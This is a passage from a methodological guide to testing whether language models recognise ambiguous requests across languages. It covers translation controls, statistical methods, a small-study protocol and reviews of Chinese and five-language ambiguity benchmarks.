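Suppose a model distinguishes ambiguous from clear requests less well in Hindi than in English, and native coders have confirmed the scoring. The Hindi text may still be responsible. To find out, a tester can change something about the items and see whether the gap changes too. Five controls work this way:

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free |
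|---|---|---|
| Native speakers relabel the translated items | The text and the model's replies | Errors, stiff wording, foreign subject matter |
| Native speakers write new items | The language, with no translation involved | Topic, difficulty, type of ambiguity |
| Writers in each language contribute items, and translators work in both directions | The content of each item | How much damage translation does in each direction |
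| Back-translation into English | The language the model reads | Errors and odd wording from either step |
| Rewriting the translation as natural prose | The language and, ideally, the meaning | Anything the rewriter changes by accident |

### Relabelling translated items

Relabelling reuses the model's existing replies. Native speakers read each Hindi request, list its reasonable readings and decide whether those readings call for different responses. The tester then recalculates the hit and false-alarm rates. If a translator translated "bat" as *chamgadar*, which means only the animal, the item is relabelled as clear, and a model that describes the animal without asking a question is correct.

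Translation can also make a clear item ambiguous. Hindi, like Finnish, uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so "Priya called Rahul because she had a fever. What should she take?" becomes *Priya ne Rahul ko phone kiya kyonki use bukhar tha. Use kya lena chahiye?*, in which either of them could be ill.

Relabeling the translated requests leaves the garbled ones in the test. It can also create a new difference between languages if annotators are stricter in one language than in another. Thellmann and colleagues had three professionals per language judge whether native test questions required cultural or regional knowledge. All three agreed on 91% of the Estonian questions but only 65% of the Norwegian ones. They agreed on 84% of the Danish questions, but kappa was only 0.25 because nearly all of those questions required such knowledge. Kappa would be similarly unhelpful if annotators saw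 only the supposedly ambiguous items, so the clear items should be mixed in. The annotators also shouldn't see the English, or they may read its ambiguity into the translation.

### Writing items natively

Native writers can use ambiguities that no English original would contain. The Hindi word *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", so *Kal ki meeting ke notes bhej do* could be a request for the notes from yesterday's meeting or the notes for tomorrow's.

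*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audits 51 multilingual benchmarks. It counts each dataset once for every language covered, and finds that 56% of these dataset-language pairs were translated from English and 36% were written natively. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher untranslated share, 61.4% of benchmarks. The two counts are compatible because one translated benchmark can cover dozens of languages, while a native one often covers only one.

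Existing native benchmarks are a poor source of ambiguous requests because their builders try to remove ambiguity. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers write questions in 31 languages and discarded any question whose ambiguity led a second person to a different answer. A tester would usually have to commission new ambiguous items.

The main weakness of this control is that the new items differ in content from the originals. If a model asks clarifying questions for 40% of the English requests and 30% of the native Hindi ones, translation can't explain the gap, but it could be because the Hindi requests contain subtler ambiguities.

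### Translating in both directions

Most tests are written in English first, so all the non-English items are translations and none of the English ones are. A crossed design avoids this by writing some of the original items in each language.

The language a test was written in can change which language a model appears to handle better. Artetxe and colleagues report that the multilingual model XLM-R was 90.5% accurate on pairs of sentences written in English and 85.5% accurate on professional Spanish translations of them. On pairs written in Spanish, it was 81.0% accurate in Spanish and 77.5% accurate on a professional English translation.

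Suppose that the model has an advantage of *E* points in English, and that translation costs *T* points in either direction. Then

*T* + *E* = 90.5 − 85.5 = 5.0

*T* − *E* = 81.0 − 77.5 = 3.5

This gives *T* = 4.25 and *E* = 0.75, so translation accounts for most of what looked like a weakness in Spanish.

The calculation assumes that translation does equal harm in both directions, which may be false for ambiguity. Translating into Hindi removes the ambiguity of "bat" and translating into English removes that of *kal*, but such losses may not be equal overall. The calculation also counts any advantage of asking about a topic in its own language as harm done by translation. In Hupkes and Bogoychev's data, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on local questions was about 6 points higher in the local language than in English. This problem should be smaller for requests that don't depend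 on local facts, like the one for a flight to Paris.

Hupkes and Bogoychev used a crossed design on a larger scale, with 500 questions per language and translators working into and out of English. Within a single language, GPT-4o's scores on local questions and on questions translated from English differed by up to 22 points, yet the ranking of the 11 models stayed the same. Translated questions may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but they are much less reliable for deciding whether one model is weaker in a particular language.

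They also compared professional translations with Google Translate's. Every model's average score was lower with machine translation, by up to 5.8 points, but scores in Russian, Swedish and Urdu tended to rise. A fixed correction for machine translation would therefore adjust scores in the wrong direction for some languages.

### Back-translation

Back-translation puts the Hindi item back into English, and the model answers that version. Since the model reads English both times, weak Hindi can't be why it behaves differently than it did on the original English item.

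Back-translation, however, can hide a loss of ambiguity. "Describe a bat" becomes *chamgadar* in Hindi, and *chamgadar* comes back as "bat". The final English matches the original, although the Hindi was unambiguous. *M-GATE* recounts a long-standing criticism of the method, that a faithful round trip doesn't guarantee a faithful text in the middle. Back-translation can also remove ambiguity that the Hindi preserved. *Kal* can mean "yesterday" or "tomorrow", so when it comes back as "tomorrow", an ambiguous Hindi request looks faulty.

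Back-translation is more useful as a screening tool. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which describes a set of questions in ten languages, gives the example of a translator who turns "which city" into a general "where", so that a country or a venue would also be an acceptable answer. Its method compares each back-translation with the original, checks that the intent and the range of acceptable answers are the same, and retranslates the failures. This could catch many requests that translation has widened, but it would miss *chamgadar*, which translates back to "bat".

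### Rewriting a translation

An editor can smooth a stiff translation without changing its content. If the model's behaviour then changes, translationese is a likely cause. But editors normally try to make a text clearer, which may remove the ambiguity being tested. For example, adding *vazan* ("weight") to a Hindi version of "Is 20 pounds a lot for a suitcase?" makes the sentence read better but ruins the test item, because the question can no longer be about price.

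Word endings can also give away an answer. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) points out that in languages whose adjectives have gender, a translated option can reveal or disguise the correct choice. A rewriter may add or remove such a clue without noticing.

### The controls tried in Chinese

*The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (Lin, Liu and Li, 2026) tries several of these controls on Chinese tests. It examines the common claim that translated benchmarks inflate scores because traces of English in the wording help a model find the answer. It calls this inflation the "translation tax". All the tests were multiple-choice, so the results are only about the controls and don't cover clarifying questions.

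One back-translation test compared three OpenAI models' accuracy on original English questions and on versions translated into Chinese and back. Pooled over 296 questions, accuracy was 2.2 points higher on the originals (95% interval 0.1 to 4.4). Without GPT-5.4-mini, which often returned empty replies, the difference was 1.5 points and the interval included zero (−0.8 to 3.9). Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because back-translation can both remove traces of the original English and add errors.

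For the native control, they compared 228 translated MMLU questions with 545 questions from regional Chinese exams:

| Model | Translated | Native | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 78.2% | +0.2 (−6.4 to 6.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 64.5% | +2.9 (−4.3 to 10.1) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80.3% | 79.1% | +1.2 (−5.7 to 7.6) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.7% | 84.5% | −7.8 (−14.3 to −1.5) |
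| Qwen-Max | 72.7% | 85.1% | −12.5 (−19.0 to −5.9) |
| GLM-4.5 | 61.2% | 57.2% | +4.0 (−3.7 to 11.5) |

The last three models come from Chinese companies. Two of them did clearly worse on the translated test. Translation may have lowered their scores, or they may have been trained on more Chinese exam material. Because the two tests contain different questions, we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

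Rewriting came closest to isolating the effect of the wording. DeepSeek's model rewrote 119 of the translated questions in more natural Chinese, and accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points across five models (−1.7 to 7.1). Average accuracy rose by 10.3 points on "high-residue" questions but fell by 1.5 on "low-residue" ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that the wording matters for only some questions.

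The selection of these groups weakens that conclusion. A question counted as high-residue if all three OpenAI models had answered the English version correctly but at least one had missed the Chinese. It counted as low-residue if all three had been right in both languages. The OpenAI models could only stay level or get worse on the low-residue questions, but had room to improve on the high-residue ones. Even rewrites that made the questions no more natural would tend to produce this pattern, because a model that misses a question in one wording will sometimes get it right in another. A second set of rewrites, equally different from the original but no more natural, would have helped to test the conclusion.

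The rewriting was also imperfect. GPT-4o passed all 119 rewrites, including a question that had lost the list of statements it asked about. One of the researchers and an independent coder then checked 50 of them by hand. On the 46 that both accepted, the average gain fell to 0.9 points (−4.2 to 6.8). In an earlier run, rewriting seemed to affect the Chinese and American models differently, but the rewritten prompts in that run, unlike the originals, printed each option's letter twice. The difference disappeared once the researchers fixed this.

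The samples are too small for any of the controls to rule out a moderate effect of translation on these models. Lin and colleagues reasonably argue that subtracting a single number cannot correct a translated score.

### Whether native tests match people's preferences better

A different way to judge a test is to ask whether the models that do well on it are the ones people prefer. Wu and colleagues compared the scores of 30 models with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. These are some of their results for Chinese:

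| Test | Origin | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | Native | 0.682 |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 0.473 |
| GlobalMMLU | Human translation | 0.487 |
| ARC (science) | Machine translation | 0.818 |
| MGSM (maths) | Human translation | 0.855 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that local benchmarks are crucial, since CMMLU matched people's votes better than either translation of MMLU did. This is a fair conclusion for exams of this kind. But the translated science and maths tests matched the votes even better, so the type of task may matter more than whether the test is native. The comparison also covers only one native test in one language. With 30 models, the 95% intervals around the correlations of 0.682 and 0.473 would overlap, with the first running from roughly 0.4 to 0.8 and the second from about 0.1 to 0.7.

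They also attribute GlobalMMLU's slightly higher correlation to human translation. In Chinese, its correlation is 0.014 higher, while the native test's is about 0.2 higher. If the native test really is better, its content is a more likely reason than translation quality.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that recent leading models' scores on INCLUDE, a collection of native exam questions, had a slight to moderate negative correlation with people's votes on the same website, now called LMArena. It attributes this to such tests measuring factual recall and reasoning more than command of a language. Writing a test natively therefore doesn't guarantee that it measures what users care about.

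Translated tests do have some value. Thellmann and colleagues reran their Nordic and Baltic comparisons, controlling for each model's score on the English version of the same questions. The translated score still helped predict the native score in six of seven comparisons.

None of this evidence shows which kind of test best predicts whether a model will ask users good questions. A tester has to compare replies to the same requests to find that out.

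### A comparison of paired items

Suppose a tester has pairs of English requests, each with an ambiguous and a clear version. A machine translates them into Hindi. A Hindi speaker then repairs a copy of each translation, for example by deleting *vazan* from the question about the suitcase and replacing "she" with Priya's name in the one about the fever. The model answers all three versions. These asking rates are invented:

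| Version | Ambiguous | Clear | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Machine-translated Hindi | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
| Repaired Hindi | 38% | 11% | 27 points |

The contrast is the rate on ambiguous requests minus the rate on clear ones. It is 15 points smaller in machine-translated Hindi than in English. Repairing the translations removes 12 of those points, which suggests that translation caused most of the shortfall.

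Nine of the 12 points come from the clear requests, where repair cuts false alarms from 20% to 11%. A test with only ambiguous requests would have missed these false alarms and shown only a five-point gap shrinking to two.

The remaining three points may reflect a weakness in Hindi, but they could also come from faults the editor missed, scoring errors or chance. With 200 ambiguous and 200 clear requests, each asked once, the 95% interval around the remainder would be about ±11 points if the samples for the two languages were independent. Using the same items in both languages narrows it to about ±7 if the replies to the two versions of an item correlate at 0.6, but that is still too wide to distinguish three points from zero.

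The editor may also make the Hindi better written than the English, which would bias the comparison in favour of Hindi. An English editor should therefore revise the originals under the same instructions. Neither editor should see the model's replies, because choosing repairs based on the model's errors can exaggerate the effect of those repairs.

The data in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* show why a tester should check the scoring and the translation together. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the Bengali maths problems:

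| | Original scoring program | Improved scoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| Corrected questions | 91.6% | 98.8% |

Either repair alone adds 1.2 points, but together they add 8.4. A researcher who tried them one at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much. Presumably some of the answers to the corrected questions used number formats that only the improved program could read.

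### When subtraction misleads

Differences in percentage points are hard to compare when the rates are near 0% or 100%. A rate of 4% can't fall by five points, however badly translation damages the items. Many models rarely ask clarifying questions, so this is a common situation. Consider a more reluctant model:

| Language | Ambiguous | Clear | Contrast | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
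| English | 4% | 0.5% | 3.5 points | 0.8 |
| Hindi | 2% | 0.2% | 1.8 points | 0.8 |

The contrast in Hindi is about half as large because the model has a higher threshold for asking in Hindi, but it separates ambiguous from clear requests equally well in both languages. The contrast also shrinks when the rate of asking is near 100%, for instance when the instructions encourage the model to ask about almost everything.

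The choice of scale matters little in the earlier example because the rates are far enough from the extremes. Sensitivity (*d′*) is 1.03 in English, 0.46 in machine-translated Hindi and 0.92 after repair, so repair removes about 81% of the shortfall on this scale and 80% in percentage points. When the two scales disagree, the tester should report both, along with the raw counts, because *d′* is unstable when false alarms are rare.

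### A regression for asking

Some repaired items will still contain errors, and some will no longer be ambiguous. A regression can take account of both by using information about each text the model read:

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>A</sub>*A* + *β*<sub>T</sub>*T* + *β*<sub>AT</sub>*AT* + *β*<sub>L</sub>*L* + *β*<sub>AL</sub>*AL* + *u*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | The probability that the reply contains a clarifying question |
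| *A* | 1 if native speakers find this version ambiguous, otherwise 0 |
| *T* | 1 if this version contains a translation error, otherwise 0 |
| *AT* | *A* × *T*, which is 1 only for ambiguous versions with an error |
| *L* | 1 for Hindi, 0 for English |
| *AL* | *A* × *L*, which is 1 only for ambiguous Hindi versions |
| *u* | How readily this pair of requests prompts questions in any version |

The *β*s are the weights the regression estimates. This regression resembles the one for accuracy in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, but *A* must describe the Hindi text itself rather than carry over the English label.

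The term *AT* is needed because an error can raise the asking rate on clear requests and lower it on ambiguous ones. Suppose errors raise the rate from 10% to 20% on clear requests and lower it from 40% to 35% on ambiguous ones. Then *β*<sub>T</sub> is 0.81 and *β*<sub>AT</sub> is −1.02, which gives a net effect of −0.21 on ambiguous requests. A regression without *AT* would combine the two effects into one coefficient, and errors might appear to have little effect.

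Of the two language terms, *β*<sub>L</sub> shows whether the model asks more or less readily about clear requests in Hindi, and *β*<sub>AL</sub> shows whether it separates ambiguous from clear requests less well there. *β*<sub>AL</sub> is therefore the relevant term for a tester interested in recognition.

This analysis needs the repaired versions. If every Hindi text contained an error and no English text did, *T* and *L* would be identical, and no regression could separate the effect of errors from the effect of Hindi.

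Adjusting for a general translation-quality score can't replace relabelling, because a good translation can still remove an ambiguity. Suppose 100 ambiguous requests are translated into Hindi and every translation scores 95 out of 100, but half of the requests are now clear. A model that asks clarifying questions about 40% of ambiguous requests and 10% of clear ones will ask about 25% of these. Since every translation has the same score, adjusting for it changes nothing, and the 15-point drop appears in the regression as an effect of Hindi.

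Varied translation quality scores don't solve the problem, because they measure fluency and accuracy rather than ambiguity. They can make it worse, since Zaranis and colleagues found that they favor translations that specify a person's gender. No adjustment can show how the model would have answered an ambiguous Hindi request if it never received one.

### A protocol for a small study

The following study compares one model in English and Hindi. The numbers are small enough for a few people to manage.

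1. **Write 100 pairs of requests.** English speakers write 50 pairs and Hindi speakers write the other 50. Each pair has an ambiguous request and a clear one that is as similar as possible. The writers should note the intended readings and include missing details as well as double meanings. New requests are safer than published ones, which the model may have seen in training. Uppadhyay and colleagues found signs of such exposure for several older benchmarks, often stronger in English.

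2. **Translate and repair.** A machine translates every request into the other language. A native speaker then repairs a copy, with a note on which ambiguity to keep. If no natural translation can keep it, the editor marks the item and doesn't force the wording. Another editor polishes the originals. This gives three versions of 200 requests, or 600 texts.

3. **Have native speakers label every text.** Three people per language list the reasonable readings without seeing the source text or the intended label. Nobody should see two versions of the same request. A bilingual person separately marks translation errors.

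4. **Choose the language of the instructions.** The simplest test sends the request alone, as an ordinary user would. If the product adds instructions, the tester should try them in both languages with each version of the request. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar separation, with parallel questions in six languages and separate control over the language of the question, the response and the check on it. Someone should also read a sample of the finished prompts, which would have exposed the doubled letters in the Chinese study.

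5. **Send each text ten times.** Each attempt should be a new conversation with the model's usual settings. This produces 6,000 replies for each language of instructions.

6. **Score the replies without showing which version produced them.** Native coders can read them all, or correct an automatic judge with a checked sample from each language. They record whether the reply asks a clarifying question, whether the answer would settle the reading, and which language the reply is in.

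7. **Calculate the contrasts.** The tester works out the asking rates for each version with the native labels, separately for requests that began in English and in Hindi. The main comparison uses pairs whose ambiguous request is ambiguous in both languages and whose clear request is clear in both. The share of pairs that qualify belongs in the results, along with *d′*.

8. **Estimate the uncertainty by resampling pairs.** A computer draws 50 pairs from each source language at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the versions and replies that belong to each pair. It recalculates the contrasts and does this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

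Resampling single replies in the last step would make the results look far too precise. Suppose a test has 100 ambiguous requests, and the model asks a clarifying question 80% of the time for half of them and never for the other half, an average of 40%. With one reply per request, the standard error is 4.9 points. With ten, it falls only to 4.1, because extra replies to the same requests give no information about requests outside the test. Resampling the 1,000 replies singly would treat them as independent and give 1.5. A tester with money left over should therefore usually spend it on more requests before more replies per request.

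A study of this size could probably detect the 15-point shortfall in the invented example if most of the pairs are still usable after translation, but it couldn't reliably detect the three-point shortfall that remained after repair.

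## Ambiguity tests beyond English

Ellinger and Groh come closest to such a paired comparison because they gave models the same ambiguous and clear items in five languages and recorded the replies. Most of the other tests considered here use only Chinese and measure whether a model can recognise an ambiguity or list its readings.

### The same items in five languages

Ellinger and Groh built their items from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Each of the 52 clear items has one thing that fits the question, and each of the 227 ambiguous items has two, like the helicopter and owl in the earlier example. They made the ambiguous items by pairing the same 52 things, so each thing appears in almost nine ambiguous items on average. One mistranslated name can therefore spoil several items.

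A plain answer to an ambiguous item counts as correct only if it names both things that fit. These are the shares of correct replies from the three strongest models, followed by GPT-4o's results when the user added "Respond in simple language":

| Model | English | French | Russian | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 47.1% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 61.2% | 61.2% | 31.3% | 65.6% | 49.8% |
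| Qwen3-32B | 75.8% | 71.4% | 63.9% | 56.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, simple language | 18.1% | 7.5% | 4.4% | 19.8% | 23.8% |

Grammatical gender is probably a bigger problem for this test than the mistranslated questions about heat and running. The Russian version of "Why can it fly?" uses *on*, the masculine pronoun. A helicopter (*vertolyot*) is masculine and an owl (*sova*) is feminine, so the Russian question can only be about the helicopter. A model that explains how the helicopter flies has interpreted the question correctly, but the scoring rule marks it wrong for leaving out the owl. The French *il* has the same effect if the owl is translated as *une chouette*, but not if it is translated as *un hibou*. If half of the nouns were masculine and the pairs were random, half of the pairs would contain exactly one masculine noun and no longer be ambiguous. The real share depends on the words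 in the test.

DeepSeek v3 and the two weakest models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, all scored lowest in Russian. Either faulty Russian test items or the models' weaker command of Russian would produce this pattern. But DeepSeek v3 scored the same in French as in English, so any faults in the French items can't have lowered every model's score equally.

Comparing two models' gaps is safer than interpreting either gap by itself. GPT-4o scored 19 points lower in Chinese than in English, while Qwen3-32B scored 7 points higher. Both received the same Chinese items, so it's unlikely that bad translation explains this difference. (It could explain part of it, because an item that has become clear penalises a model that names one thing and not a model that names everything.)

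The share of correct replies doesn't show how often a model told the user about the ambiguity. Averaged over the five languages, GPT-4o made a plain request for clarification on 4.8% of the ambiguous items and Qwen3-32B on 8.0%. Hedging, as in "If you mean the owl…", was much more common, at 35% and 41%. Ellinger and Groh show the full split by language only in a chart, but they give some of the figures in the text, and the averages make it possible to work out most of the rest. If refusals were rare, the two models flagged uncertainty about this often:

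| Model | English | Russian | French | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 54% | about 25% on average across French, Chinese and Arabic | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 59% | 51% | 56% | about 23% |

GPT-4o's 62% correct replies in Chinese must therefore include many that covered both interpretations. Qwen flagged uncertainty at fairly similar rates in four languages but less than half as often in Arabic. Averaged over the languages, it hedged or asked for clarification on 49% of the ambiguous items and up to 30% of the clear ones. That gives a *d′* of about 0.5, so a lot of its caution had little to do with ambiguity.

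Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for simple language had a larger effect than changing the language. GPT-4o's requests for clarification fell from 4.8% to 0.09% of replies (one in 1,135), and Chinese moved ahead of English. Because one sentence changed the order of the languages, that order is weak evidence about the languages themselves.

### Words from each language

Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, avoided translating the ambiguous items. They collected between 254 and 380 words with several senses in each of the same five languages, and asked models "What is the definition of…?" in that language. A reply passed if it gave more than one definition, mentioned that there were others, or asked for context. These are the pass rates for two of the models:

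| Model | English | French | Arabic | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 15% | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95% | 87% | 98% | 90% | 100% |

The test used different words in each language, which could explain a small difference between languages but not one as large as Llama's. Qwen passed the test on nearly all of the same words, so those words did have other senses to mention, and the automatic judge could recognise replies that mentioned them. This is fairly strong evidence that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, told users about other senses much less often in other languages than in English.

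The test doesn't show whether a model would ask a clarifying question, because listing two definitions is enough to pass. It also includes no words with a single sense, so a model that always added "this word has other meanings" would score 100%. After Ellinger and colleagues trained Llama to give more complete definitions, it passed at least 98% of the time in every language. But it replied in English to users of every language except Russian, and the score didn't penalise this.

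### CHA-Gen

Tests of a single language more often use native items. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHA-Gen, a set of 5,712 short Chinese sentences and phrases, 2,414 ambiguous and 3,298 clear. The set is based on the linguist Feng Zhiwei's theory that some grammatical structures become ambiguous only with certain words. In English, for example, "saw the child with a telescope" has two readings, but "saw the child with a bag" has only one because a bag isn't used for seeing.

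Feng described 18 such structures in Chinese. One is a string of three nouns, as in *jinkou feiji yinqing* ("imported aircraft engine"), where either the engine or the aircraft is imported. Mo and colleagues filled the structures in three stages:

1. People wrote or found a few examples of each structure, and language models generated many more.
2. A grammar program removed sentences that didn't fit the structure and checked the rest for ambiguity. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, then gave its own verdict.
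3. Two people reviewed the sentences that DeepSeek-R1 had labelled ambiguous.

The third stage catches clear sentences mislabeled as ambiguous, but not ambiguous sentences mislabeled as clear. If DeepSeek-R1 missed an ambiguity, the sentence could stay among the clear items, and a model would lose a point for detecting it.

The proportion of ambiguous sentences also varies by structure. One structure has 33 ambiguous sentences and 653 clear ones, while another has 307 ambiguous and 130 clear. Someone who ignored the words and gave every sentence the more common label for its structure would be right 65.8% of the time.

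None of the 12 open models did as well as that when they had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. Mo and colleagues took whichever of the two answers the model gave the higher probability as its first word. They ran the same test on CHAmbi, an earlier Chinese dataset with 893 ambiguous and 1,784 clear sentences. They report accuracy and macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, and together these determine the hit and false-alarm rates in the table:

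| Model | Test | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "clear" | CHA-Gen | 57.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CHA-Gen | 58.3% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CHA-Gen | 62.7% | 39% | 20% |
| Always says "clear" | CHAmbi | 66.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CHAmbi | 55.7% | 26% | 29% |

Qwen2.5-14B had the best macro-F1 score on both tests. It showed some ability to recognise ambiguity on CHA-Gen but did slightly worse than guessing on CHAmbi. Other models mostly gave the same answer to everything. Google's Gemma 3 4B, for example, scored 42.5% on CHA-Gen, where always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 42.3%.

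In a second task, the models saw an ambiguous and a clear sentence together and had to pick the more ambiguous one. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first would score 50%. On CHA-Gen, the models scored between 51% and 56%. On CHAmbi, nine of the 12 scored below 50%, and the smallest Gemma scored 26%. A score that low means the model responded to a difference between the sentences but mistook it for a sign that the clear one was more ambiguous. GPT-4o made a similar error when it called most of AmbigQA's disambiguated rewrites ambiguous.

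Step-by-step reasoning made the answers more balanced and improved most models' macro-F1 scores, though accuracy on the yes-or-no task often fell. The tasks remained hard for the models even with this reasoning. Mo and colleagues warn that testing with one-word answers may underestimate what models can do. The largest model they tested has 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

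### Three ways the reasoning failed

Mo and colleagues read the reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote before its verdicts and found three kinds of mistake. They give examples but no counts.

In "ambiguity blindness", the model misses the second reading. It took *zhaogu huayuan de yuanding* to mean only "the gardener who tends the garden", but the phrase can also mean "take care of the garden's gardener".

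"Ambiguity misattribution" is when a model calls something ambiguous for the wrong reason. *Xihuan de shi Xiaoming* can mean that Xiaoming is the one who likes something or the one somebody likes. Qwen correctly chose it as the more ambiguous of two sentences, but only because the sentence doesn't say who likes Xiaoming. A test that checked only the verdict would have marked this answer correct. Whether Qwen's reason was wrong depends on the definition of ambiguity. CHA-Gen counts only structural ambiguities, but under a broader definition that includes missing details, an unnamed person would be a good reason to ask.

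"Premature ambiguity resolution" occurs when the model finds both readings and then dismisses one. For *quanbu sunhuai de jiqi shebei*, it listed "all the damaged machinery" and "the completely damaged machinery", called the first more natural, and answered that the phrase was clear. This is a mistake only if the second reading is reasonable as well as grammatically possible. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that common usage makes some of their sentences less ambiguous in practice. For example, nearly all their models' translations of *baohu de shi ruozhe* were about protecting the weak, and none were about the weak protecting someone. Native speakers who count only reasonable readings when labelling CHA-Gen's sentences might therefore move some of them to the clear group.

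### Semantic entropy

A model's output may reflect an ambiguity that the model can't identify when asked. To test for this, Mo and colleagues had models translate each Chinese sentence into English 50 times. If a model is uncertain which reading is right, its translations should differ in meaning.

They measured this with semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023. A program groups the translations by meaning, then applies the entropy formula used in Intent-Sim to each group's share of the translations.

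If all 50 translations of *jinkou feiji yinqing* mean that the engine is imported, the entropy is 0. If 25 mean this and the other 25 mean that the aircraft is imported, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms).

The grouping has to detect small differences, such as the one between "fully enclosed space" and "all enclosed space". Mo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge 200,000 pairs of translations, trained a smaller model on those judgments, and used it to compare the remaining pairs.

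Entropy was higher on average for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones in all 11 models they tested, on both CHA-Gen and CHAmbi. They also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, which have had further training to follow instructions. Here are two of the comparisons on CHA-Gen:

| Model | Ambiguous | Clear | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
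| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 1.61 | 1.31 | 0.30 | 1.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 1.32 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 1.33 |

Instruction tuning greatly reduced the variation. Mo and colleagues also conclude that it made the models less responsive to ambiguity, since the difference in variation between ambiguous and clear sentences shrank. But variation fell for clear sentences too, and the *ratio* between the two groups was higher after tuning in nine of the ten comparisons across the two datasets. The base models' translations were also worse on average, so some of their variation was probably error.

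A clearer effect of tuning appears in single sentences. *Baohu zhuren de mao* can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". These are the shares of translations with each meaning, leaving out poor ones:

| Model | The cat protects | Protect the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0% | 100% |

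The two tuned models gave opposite readings, and each repeated the same reading every time. Testing either model for consistency by repeating the request would reveal no problem.

Semantic entropy also misses ambiguities that survive translation. If a Chinese sentence omits a detail and the English does too, all 50 translations can be the same. Of the ambiguity types in CHAmbi, missing information had the smallest share of pairs in which translations of the ambiguous sentence varied more than those of the clear one. Unclear pronouns had the second smallest. Missing details, such as the departure city for a flight, are among the most useful things to ask about, so low translation entropy isn't a good reason for a model to skip a question.

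### Two other Chinese datasets

CHAmbi's sentences come mostly from the internet and average 19 characters, compared with 7 in CHA-Gen. They cover more types of ambiguity, but it isn't possible to generate thousands more on demand. In one test, models had to say whether a sentence was ambiguous. In another, they had to judge what followed from it, since an ambiguous sentence can support more than one conclusion.

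For *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had native speakers collect about 900 ambiguous sentences from their own writing, everyday speech, online searches and AI-generated text. The annotators listed every plausible reading of each sentence and wrote a clear version for each reading. The sentences are longer and more natural than CHA-Gen's. In one, a man in a park admires a *dujuan* on a branch, and the word can mean either a cuckoo or an azalea. In about 40% of the sentences, the meaning depends on the situation, as when a nurse asks a patient, "Can you close the window?"

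DeepSeek-R1 recognised ambiguity best of the eight language models, with a macro-F1 score of 62.6. A much smaller text classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on part of the dataset scored 91.8. They balanced the training and test sets by type of ambiguity but don't mention keeping each sentence in the same set as its clear versions. The classifier may have learned from near-copies of the test sentences, or from wording that people tend to use when they make something clear, so its higher score doesn't show that it understood ambiguity better. DeepSeek-R1's score rose to 87.0 when its prompt included retrieved examples, and the same near-copies could have helped it.

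Reasoning step by step lowered the scores of six of the eight models, whereas it raised the scores of most models that Mo and colleagues tested. Many of their models began by giving nearly the same answer to everything, so anything that varied the answers could raise macro-F1. The models in this test may have had less to gain. In English, too, GPT-4o did worse when Ellinger and Groh told it to use common sense first and ask if any ambiguity remained. It asked more often, but its share of correct replies fell from 81% to 44% because about half the time it settled on only one of the two things.

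Wu and colleagues also tested interpretation by having models list a sentence's meanings. The three Gemma 2 models found only 27% to 32% of the readings the annotators had listed, and telling them the sentence was ambiguous changed this by less than a percentage point. The matching may have been too strict, though, since a model that always found exactly one of two readings would score 50%.

Another multilingual benchmark, MUCAR, pairs text with images. A picture of a bird would show which meaning of *dujuan* is intended, so such an item tests whether a model uses the picture. Testing whether the model asks for clarification when it needs to would also require sending the same sentence without the picture.

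### Finding missing details in Chinese and English

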